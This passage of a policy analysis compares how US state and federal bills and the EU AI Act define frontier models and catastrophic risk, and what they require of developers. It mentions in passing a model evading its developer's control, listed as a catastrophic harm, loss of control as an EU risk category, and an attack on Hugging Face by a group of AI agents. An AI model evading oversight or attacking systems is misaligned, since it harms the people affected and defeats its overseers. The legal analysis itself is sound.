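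If the price of a chip-hour falls below about $1.36, the same computation costs less than $100 million. The final text of SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, so later price changes didn't affect a model's status. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date. If that means the current price, a system could stop being covered because cloud companies cut their rates, even though it was no less dangerous. The secretary of homeland security would determine the price and could perhaps prevent this, but putting a date in the bill would be simpler.

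A developer could avoid the compute threshold by cutting the training data from 40 trillion tokens to 37 trillion, which would bring total compute, including reinforcement learning, to about 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The model would probably be almost as good, and California's law would not apply to it.

Even an honest developer may have trouble counting its training compute. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. In this example, counting a repeated 5 percent of the original run would raise the total from 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations to just over 10²⁶, even before any reinforcement learning. They also ask whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data and the compute spent on failed experiments that contributed nothing to the final model. If states with identical thresholds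 answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

The laws may differ on whether they cover outsiders who fine-tune a model. If the company publishes the weights after the original run and a startup does the reinforcement learning, the finished model has used more than 10²⁶ operations, but the startup has performed less than a tenth of them. SB 53 would not cover the startup, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks that wording and could be read to cover the startup, though only in the lowest tier.

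### A laboratory with large spending and almost no revenue

Suppose a laboratory trains the same model after spending $4 billion of investors' money over three years. It uses the model for its own research, sells only a little consulting, and has had $10 million in revenue.

In California, the laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish and follow a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it has spent four times the amount needed for the middle tier, but the bill also requires a minimum revenue, which the laboratory misses by $40 million. According to a statement on the website of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", but the revenue test would keep this laboratory out of the middle tier despite its spending. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it either.

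The final text of SB 1047 would have covered the laboratory because its coverage depended only on the model. The original RAISE Act would also have covered it, since it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The EU AI Act has no revenue test either, although the laboratory might argue that a model it never offers to anyone is not on the European market.

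Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures risk. The case for a revenue test is that a company with customers can usually afford lawyers and auditors, and that regulators may see a widely used product as a greater danger. But a laboratory that keeps its best model to itself has less revenue and less outside scrutiny, which is a reason to watch it more closely. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $50 million over three years is low enough that few companies spending at this rate would stay below it for long. California's $500 million threshold is more likely to leave out a serious developer.

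Dropping the revenue condition from the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act would fix the problem without burdening small firms, which do not spend $1 billion on AI development.

### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Bullock and colleagues warn that a definition resting on several layers of proxies can drift from its purpose. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

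Better training methods cause some of this drift. If a new technique produced the same abilities with half the compute, the model in the example would need 5.3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $74 million. It would fall below every American threshold in the table that depends on compute or its price, but the EU would still cover it. Distillation can have a similar effect, since most of the compute went into training the larger model. A developer can also reuse parts of existing models or expand a small model into a bigger one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists both among the techniques that other researchers have identified for staying below a threshold.

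A more basic difficulty is inference, the computing done each time somebody uses a model after it has been trained. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in those fields.

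Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that can reason longer or try many times. His figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would put the second model below the European threshold as well as the American ones. He finds that neither the EU act nor Executive Order 14110 attached any obligation to inference.

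Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large training runs. He thought that bigger initial training runs might soon stop producing better models, though he acknowledged disagreement. His legal argument does not depend on that forecast, because thresholds lose accuracy whenever inference contributes a large share of capability, even if bigger training runs keep improving models. He adds that the EU act regulates "models", whereas much of the danger may come from "systems" and "agents" that combine a model with software tools.

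A group of small models can pose a risk that none of them poses alone. Developers increasingly split a task among many agents working in parallel. Running several hundred copies of a model instead of one does not change the compute used to train it, so a threshold based on training compute does not account for the number of copies. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents worked as a group.

Thresholds can also cover too many models. If, for illustration, the price of compute halved every two years, the $147 million model would cost about $18 million after six years. Many firms and some universities could then afford to reach a threshold that only a handful of companies could reach when lawmakers chose it. The law would still treat their models as frontier models, even though they would be far behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators, with more developers to oversee,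 would have less attention for the dangerous ones.

The two errors can occur together. In 2030, a 10²⁶ threshold might cover dozens of unremarkable models and miss a new one that was trained unusually efficiently. Adding a cost condition, as California did to SB 1047, would exclude some of the unremarkable models but would not cover the new one.

Compute is still useful as a trigger. A regulator can check the compute a developer reports against chip purchases and electricity bills. Compute is also harder to manipulate than the number of parameters or the size of a dataset, and no other property of a model has been shown to work better. Ansari concludes that compute is a good way to find models that deserve a closer look, but a poor basis for an entire system of regulation.

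### Who can change the thresholds

A legislature can accept an imperfect threshold if someone has the power to correct it. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, a type of regulation that the EU's legislators authorize it to adopt. It can also add new benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could raise the figure as ordinary models become larger, or lower it if efficient models become dangerous.

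SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, but not change the $100 million cost condition, which was written into the statute. Since a model had to meet both conditions, lowering the compute threshold would not have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million.

California took a more cautious approach in SB 53. The state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. This protects companies from sudden changes by officials. It also makes updates slow, because each recommendation has to pass both chambers as a bill, and a developer could train and release several models in the meantime.

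At the other extreme, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary of homeland security to update the definitions of the covered technology and the covered companies within 90 days of enactment and every year afterward. The secretary would consider the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do, how developers make the weights available, and any other factor that seemed relevant. Such a broad power could repair every defect described above, including new models' lack of revenue. But a secretary opposed to regulation could also use it to define the covered companies so narrowly that none remained, and companies would find it hard to plan for a definition that might change each year.

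The FRONTIER Act would let the responsible official, an under secretary of commerce for AI security, raise the thresholds but never lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The ban on lowering the thresholds does not fit the bill's criteria, which require the official to choose the level that best covers the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms allow a dangerous model to use less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. The official could not lower it even with proof that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations were dangerous.

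The drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that officials could not gradually extend the law to them. They could have done so by fixing the spending thresholds and letting officials raise or lower the compute threshold. If a lower compute threshold then covered a small company's model, the company would enter only the bottom tier.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, takes the most restrictive approach. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Changing the definition would require a joint resolution of Congress, so updating the threshold would be about as hard as passing another law.

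Some delay is unavoidable in the United States. Agencies can act faster than Congress, but they have to follow rulemaking procedures, and companies can sue. Bullock and colleagues also point to the end of Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that wants to extend a definition is now better off with explicit permission from Congress than with a vague definition to interpret.

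### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose to avoid most of these problems by covering companies instead of models. A law would apply to anyone who had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that the threshold could also be based on compute spending alone.

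They argue that frontier AI resembles banking more than it resembles drugs, because developers constantly change their models and combine them with other software. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, but regulators watch a bank as a whole because its products can become dangerous overnight if it is badly run. Much of the danger from AI also has little to do with any single model. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

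A company-based law would also not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one. Developers could report at fixed intervals on all the systems they were building and using, and again before any decision likely to increase capabilities sharply. The laboratory with no revenue would be covered if it spent enough in a single year. Because the trigger includes planned spending, the duties could begin before the first training run.

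One objection is that companies would divide their spending among subsidiaries to avoid coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to look behind such arrangements in banking and labor law, and that such a division would be obvious because the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. Their reply is persuasive, provided the statute defines affiliates more carefully than the FRONTIER Act does.

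They say less about dangerous capabilities spreading beyond the largest companies. If a firm with a budget of $50 million could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger would not cover it. They concede that they have no very good answer, and recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They think strict controls on who may possess powerful models might be justified in that case, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

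Their sample clause also counts only research that aims at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which leaves more room for dispute than a spending figure suggests. A company could deny having that aim, and the parties would be arguing about human-level AI before they had agreed whether the law applied. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending is plainer and would work better.

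Lawmakers have begun to combine the two approaches. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer by whether it has trained a model above a compute threshold, and use the company's size to decide how extensive its obligations are. They then regulate matters that concern the whole company, such as internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such combinations as a sensible intermediate step. However, a company that spent $20 billion and reached the frontier with many models of 9 × 10²⁵ operations each would have no obligations, because none of its models would cross the threshold. Lawmakers could close this gap by covering any developer that either trains a model above the threshold or spends more than a set amount.

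### Defining models by what they can do

A law could also drop the proxies and cover models that have dangerous capabilities, as Executive Order 14110 did in its main definition. This is appealing because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous however much it cost to train. Such a law would also cover small models, distilled models and models that owe their capabilities to the computation they use at inference.

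A duty that begins before or during training cannot depend on a test of the finished model. Developers may also disagree in good faith about what a test shows, or discover a capability months after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it, even though the public depends on companies to look.

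The May 2024 text of SB 1047 partly avoided this problem by using the performance that could reasonably be expected of a model based on its compute, so a developer could not escape coverage by refusing to run the tests. But the standard for comparison was the models of 2024, and abilities that were exceptional then soon became ordinary. Within a few years the clause might have covered many cheap models, so it would have needed regular updating too.

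The EU's combination looks the most durable in the table. The compute figure gives developers early notice, a capability test can cover models below it, developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can raise or lower the figure. The combination lacks a spending test, which would help officials identify a well-funded laboratory before it trained any models. It also needs officials who can tell which small models are dangerous, and if the AI Office has as few resources as Caputo fears, models below 10²⁵ operations may receive little attention.

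## How grave and how likely must the harm be?

When a company's model crosses a coverage threshold, its main safety duties under California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act concern "catastrophic risk", not every possible harm. The two texts define the term in nearly the same words. New York adopted California's definition in *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act.

### Catastrophic risk, element by element

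In California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
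- carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

In negligence law, a danger is usually "foreseeable" if a reasonable person could have anticipated it. A developer therefore can't ignore a risk merely because the harm has never happened before.

"Material" is harder to interpret because the statute gives no probability. It could mean that the chance itself must be appreciable, in which case a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic might not count. It could also mean that a tiny chance is material if the harm would be large enough. The U.S. Supreme Court took the second approach in securities law in Basic v. Levinson (1988), weighing both the probability of a merger and its importance to the company. That reading would suit frontier AI better, since the worst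 outcomes may also be the least likely.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly loose test of causation. The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had a much tighter test for harm that a person inflicted with a model's help. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Releasing a model rarely makes any particular terrorist attack probable, so this clause might have excluded much of the misuse that worried legislators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither state's law now contains it.

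Deaths and serious injuries presumably count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 35 serious injuries would be enough. Property damage is counted separately, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds cyber weapons to the weapons clause, closing a gap in California's SB 53. In SB 53, neither the weapons clause nor the cyberattack clause covers a criminal who uses a model to write malicious software and then directs the attack himself. The weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons, and the cyberattack clause applies only when no human meaningfully oversees the model.

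The same clause of the FRONTIER Act replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", which creates a new problem. Once a company has released a model to everyone, its lawyers could argue that any help the model gives is publicly available. The sponsors can't have wanted that. They could prevent it by specifying that help counts as publicly available only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, a phrase the bill uses elsewhere.

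### Harms the definition leaves out

A deadly accident may fall outside the definition if the model simply made a mistake. For example, a frontier model running a regional power grid without supervision might misjudge demand on a freezing night and cause a blackout that kills 200 people. The model would not have helped anyone build a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control, and a careless mistake is not normally murder or assault. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered a wider range of crimes, including those based on recklessness or gross negligence, so a bad enough mistake might have counted.

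Many small harms do not add up to a catastrophe either. If hundreds of unrelated criminals release AI agents that commit 40,000 thefts averaging $50,000, the victims lose $2 billion, but no single incident comes near $1 billion. If one group of agents carried out all the thefts under a common plan, a prosecutor could argue that they formed a single incident, a term the statute does not define. The original RAISE Act did not require the harm to come from a single incident, and neither did the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

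Financial losses count only if they are losses of property. SB 53 includes intangible property but excludes any fall in the value of equity. Legislators added this exemption while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If an AI agent's attack on a stock exchange wiped out $80 billion in share value, none of that loss would count. A fall in bond prices might count, because bonds are not equity.

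The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since share prices fall for many reasons and a modest attack on a very large company could easily reduce its market value by $1 billion. But the definition is unclear about losses unrelated to shares. If an attack shut down a payment network for three days and shops lost $3 billion in sales, a court might treat the loss as purely economic and not as damage to property. The original RAISE Act referred to "rights in money or property", which would have given the state a somewhat better argument.

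SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also exclude risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A model that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under these definitions. The case is harder if a model collects steps from 40 obscure papers, corrects the errors and produces a working recipe for a nerve agent. The exclusion probably would not apply, because the complete recipe was not public even though every fact in it was.

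SB 1047 handled this less well because it excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model, and those sources could include smaller AI models. In a LessWrong debate, *My takes on SB 1047*, one participant argued that developers' liability depended on whether an ordinary person could get the information, not whether they knew it, and that existing models already made nearly everything accessible. On that reading, the exclusion would have covered more information as small models improved. SB 53 avoids this by not counting any foundation model as a public source.

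Lawful activity by the federal government is also excluded, so a lawful military cyberattack would not count, though the same attack by a foreign government could.

### Critical harm and systemic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, defined "critical harm" to include "mass casualties" (which it did not quantify), at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or autonomous crimes, and other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. The last category could have covered the blackout, but a developer would have had to guess which unlisted harms a court might later consider comparable.

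Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act does not quantify this risk.

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | Single incident? | How the harm must arise |
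|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes with limited oversight, comparable grave harms |
| Original RAISE Act (repealed) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons, serious crimes without meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 (in force) and amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes, evading control |
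| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |
| EU AI Act (in force) | No figure | No figure | No | Any way specific to high-impact capabilities |

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice makes the definition more specific. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that require particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The American definitions have no equivalent of harmful manipulation. If a model deceived millions of voters during an election, European regulators could treat that as a systemic risk, but it would not be a catastrophic risk under California's definition.

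Developers must always assess these four risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that they are also expected to identify other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so Maldonado goes too far in writing that the code narrows systemic risk to the four. The blackout and the 40,000 thefts could therefore qualify in Europe if the danger was specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

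### Unreasonable risk

These definitions establish which harms matter, but a law that restricts the release of models also has to settle how much risk of those harms is acceptable. SB 53 leaves this to developers, who set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe how they will respond when a model reaches them.

An early version of SB 1047 set a demanding standard. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety. The final version instead prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

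"Unreasonable" also comes from negligence law. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. In practice, courts also consider customs and expectations. SB 1047 listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how faithfully it had followed its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of similar developers. The comparison would have put pressure on a company whose protocol was worse than its rivals', but much less if protocols were poor across the industry.

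Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* describes reasonable care as the default standard in common law and stresses that nobody would have to "prove" anything or prevent every harm. That is right about the bill's duties of care, but its ban on release was stricter because it depended on the risk itself, not on how hard the developer had tried to reduce it. A company that tested a model carefully but misjudged its risk could still have violated the ban.

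The original RAISE Act similarly banned deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability". The label partly fits, because good intentions were no defense, but a developer could still take a reasonable risk. The 2026 amendments repealed the ban without a similar replacement.

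### When benefits must outweigh the risk

The FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. An independent verification organization (IVO) would apply this test to the largest developers. An emergency order would instead require that the risk be "imminent".

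Suppose a model has $20 billion in expected benefits and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss.

Expected loss = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The benefits exceed the expected loss by $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail under a rule that forbade any such chance of a trillion-dollar loss, however large the benefits. With these figures, the FRONTIER Act would allow a chance of up to 2 percent.

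Refusing the model would mean giving up the $20 billion. But averages are a poor guide when one bad outcome could be ruinous. Every such model would pass, but if developers released 50 of them over several years and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one trillion-dollar catastrophe would be about 39 percent.

The test also permits risks that a developer could cheaply avoid. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the chance of disaster, reducing the expected loss by $5 billion. Omitting it would be negligent under Hand's formula, but the FRONTIER Act's definition would not require it, because the model passes without it. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk its developer may leave in place. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

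Much depends on what counts as a benefit. If customers could get $17 billion of the $20 billion from an older, safer model, the new one adds only $3 billion, less than its expected loss. The bill refers to the model's anticipated benefits but does not specify whether to subtract what people would have had anyway. It could also allow all benefits to be weighed against catastrophic risks alone, so the 40,000 thefts would not count against the model.

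The bill also does not specify how to compare lives with money. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure the U.S. Department of Transportation has used in recent years, a pandemic that killed a million people would be a $13 trillion loss. A model with $20 billion in benefits could then have at most about a 1 in 650 chance of causing such a pandemic.

### Who estimates the probabilities

In all of these texts, the developer makes the first estimate. It has the best information about its model and a strong commercial reason to be optimistic. Under SB 1047, a court could have disagreed with the developer's estimate if the attorney general had sued. The FRONTIER Act would have IVOs judge the largest developers, using methods that a Commerce Department official had approved in advance. In Europe, according to CSET, developers who follow the code must repeat their assessment and add safeguards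 until every identified risk is acceptable, but they largely decide what "acceptable" means. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), for instance, contains the company's own method for deciding when a risk is unacceptable.

Nobody has shown that they can estimate such probabilities accurately. An analyst might break the 1 in 100 figure into four parts: a 20 percent chance that a capable group tries to misuse the model, a 25 percent chance that the model can help enough, a 40 percent chance that its safeguards fail, and a 50 percent chance that the attack then succeeds. These multiply to 1 percent. If each estimate is double the true value, the true figure is about 1 in 1,600, and if each is half the true value, it is 16 percent. The expected loss therefore ranges from about $600 million to $160 billion, so the model could pass easily or fail badly depending on the size and direction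 of the errors.

Testing can narrow some of this range. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps with a task and how often its safeguards fail, but testing the model won't tell them whether a terrorist group will try to use it. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Even the best available methods may not distinguish a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 3 percent chance, and in the worked example that difference decides whether the model passes.

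A track record would not help soon either. A statistician would need about 150 comparable releases without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the chance of one was below 2 percent per release. Frontier models change too quickly for that many to be comparable. Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, by contrast, have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail.

A cost-benefit test could still work if verifiers reported a range instead of a single number and approved a model only if it passed near the pessimistic end. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, so officials could probably adopt this approach without an amendment. The test would then be considerably stricter, and the model in the example would fail until its developer added safeguards or produced better evidence.

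## What must a developer do before training, using or releasing a model?

An estimate of catastrophic risk affects a model's development or use only if a rule requires the developer to act on it. In California, developers write most of that rule, whereas the strictest proposals would have a regulator write it and would require a license before training begins.

### Publishing a safety framework and following it

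Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

SB 53 made the practice compulsory for large developers in California. They must describe how they set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they test models against those thresholds and what safeguards they apply. They must also explain how they use the results to decide whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must then follow their framework. New York's amended RAISE Act will impose much the same duty from January 1, 2027.

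Neither state sets a pass mark, so a failed test bars release only if the developer has promised this in its own framework. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a beginner substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both find that their new models give such help and release them anyway, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. Because companies must comply with their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise less. Having to publish the frameworks gives them a reason to promise more, since customers and journalists can compare the promises, but many published frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that are hard to compare.

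A company can also keep two sets of rules. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will submit one document for the law and another "for real". The explanation may be innocent, since few lawyers would advise a client to make every research ambition legally enforceable. Either way, readers of a company's best-known safety policy can't assume the state will enforce it.

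Developers may revise their frameworks too. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a company could raise a threshold and release a model before explaining the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some updates reflect better evidence, so a law shouldn't freeze the thresholds, but it could require developers to publish their reasons before a change takes effect.

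Section 4(a) of the FRONTIER Act copies most of California's list, and section 3(b) goes further. In the July text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, section 3(b) would require the under secretary of commerce for AI security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The under secretary could therefore rule out vague promises like the one in the example above. But section 4(a) does not mention these minimum requirements, so the sponsors should add a clause requiring every framework to meet them. They should also restore California's item on applying safeguards, which the federal list omits even though a later item refers back to "such mitigation".

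### Reporting on a model at release

A framework describes what a company intends to do with its models in general. Section 4(d) of the FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to publish a report on each new model before or when it is released. The report would list every catastrophic risk assessment conducted under the framework, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The developer would also have to publish a new report for a substantial modification, such as publishing the weights, if the modification called for a new risk assessment. SB 53 imposes a similar duty.

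Section 4(d) would not bar release after a bad result. A developer could publish a report disclosing a serious danger and release the model at the same time, and the report would be lawful if it was accurate. Outsiders would know what the company knew, but they would have no time to object before the release. A two-week gap between report and release would give researchers a chance to find errors and would burden the developer only modestly.

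The duty applies even to the smallest frontier developers, but they aren't required to have a framework, so they may have no assessments to list. Such a company could comply by publishing its contact details, the model's intended uses, the languages the model supports and a few similar facts.

Developers could black out trade secrets and details of their safeguards, but they would have to justify each redaction and send the under secretary an unredacted copy. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had hidden information that would help people misuse the model or an embarrassing test score.

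The bill doesn't count a model as released if outsiders receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. Without this exception, the report would be due before the outside tests it is supposed to describe. But a company might give 10,000 paying customers a "preview", ask for their comments and call it an evaluation. If somebody challenges that claim, it should fail, because the exception requires development or evaluation to be the "primary purpose" of sharing the model.

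### Reporting on internal use every three months

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model on March 1 and gives customers access on July 1. The public report is due that day, after the company's engineers have used the model for four months to write software and run experiments.

To cover this earlier period, both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to send the government a confidential summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the federal bill would send it to the under secretary. If the company's summaries are due at the end of February and May, officials will first learn of the March model after three months of internal use.

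Developers in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the under secretary must agree to the change. The federal wording is better because a company racing to finish a model has a reason to prefer a yearly summary. California also requires a summary of "any" assessment, which on its own would not oblige a developer to carry one out, but the framework duty separately requires large developers to describe how they manage internal risks.

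These quarterly summaries help officials follow trends, such as how much of its research a company has handed over to AI, but they come too late to prevent an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face. Requiring a summary before the first internal use of any model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors would mostly solve this problem, and the quarterly summaries could then cover changes.

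### The European risk procedure

Article 55 of the EU AI Act holds developers to an external standard. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, and must document adversarial tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use. The article sets no numerical pass mark.

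The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns this into a procedure. A developer that signs the code first writes a framework, which includes the points during development at which it will run lighter evaluations. Before release it carries out a full assessment, starting by identifying the systemic risks, beginning with the four the code lists, and writing scenarios for how each could lead to harm. It then gathers evidence from published research and past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be.

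Next the developer has to compare its findings with measurable risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error. It may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment. The developer normally sends a report explaining its decision to the European Commission's AI Office by the day of release.

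For example, a company might decide that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can break into a well-defended practice network in more than 20 percent of attempts. Suppose a new model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, or 15 percent. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 38 percent, so the model's true success rate could be above the limit. A company that took the margin for error seriously would have to run many more attempts or add the safeguards anyway.

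The code is stricter than the American frameworks because a bad result prevents the company from proceeding, even if the company would have preferred to promise less. The developer still chooses the 20 percent, although the AI Office can question the choice. The code covers training and internal use when the model is meant for the European market.

### Government testing without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate every frontier model before release. Khan (2026), in a critique with the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block the release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Some models would therefore go untested if the agency were understaffed.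 Anthropic's rival framework, published eight days later, would have let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed.

Khan's main objection is that the blueprint relies on measurements that do not exist. There is no agreed way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement or the danger of losing control of a model, or even to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would measure. The blueprint also uses "severe risk" in several provisions without defining it.

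The timing makes this worse, because the blueprint would override state laws on the same risks. If Congress overrode those laws first, SB 53's duties could disappear years before the federal tests were ready. Khan is right about the danger, but the argument is more about the order of the steps than about government testing. CAISI will learn to test models partly by testing them. Congress could leave state law in force until the agency had published its methods and used them on several models.

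The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy evaluate models. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers and staff cleared to work on nuclear secrets. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model unless they took part in the program. A company that cooperated fully but failed every test could still release its model. The bill would also require the department to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress about a year after enactment.

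Because the prohibition applies to release, a developer could train a model and use it internally without entering the program. Access to the weights would let government scientists examine a model more closely than they could through a chat window, but each additional copy makes theft more likely. The bill should specify where the department may keep the weights and when it must delete them.

### Licensing

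ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, would go further than the approval rules in the MONITOR Act and the Sanders and Casar bill, with three separate licenses:

- a training license for any model above 10²⁵ operations, which requires a detailed plan for reducing risk and shutting the system down
- a compute license for cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second
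- an application license for products built on a licensed model, with automatic approval when they add no significant capability

The regulator would set the pass mark and could refuse permission before training, so its oversight would cover internal use from the beginning. The regulator could also order a model shut down.

The compute license would cover many more facilities than the training license. A data center at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. It would take only 250 of the chips from the earlier worked example, which each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, to reach that threshold. Universities and ordinary businesses own clusters of that size. ControlAI wants to prevent a developer from splitting its training among many small sites, but a threshold ten times higher would exempt most of these owners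 and still cover any facility that could perform 10²⁵ operations in four months.

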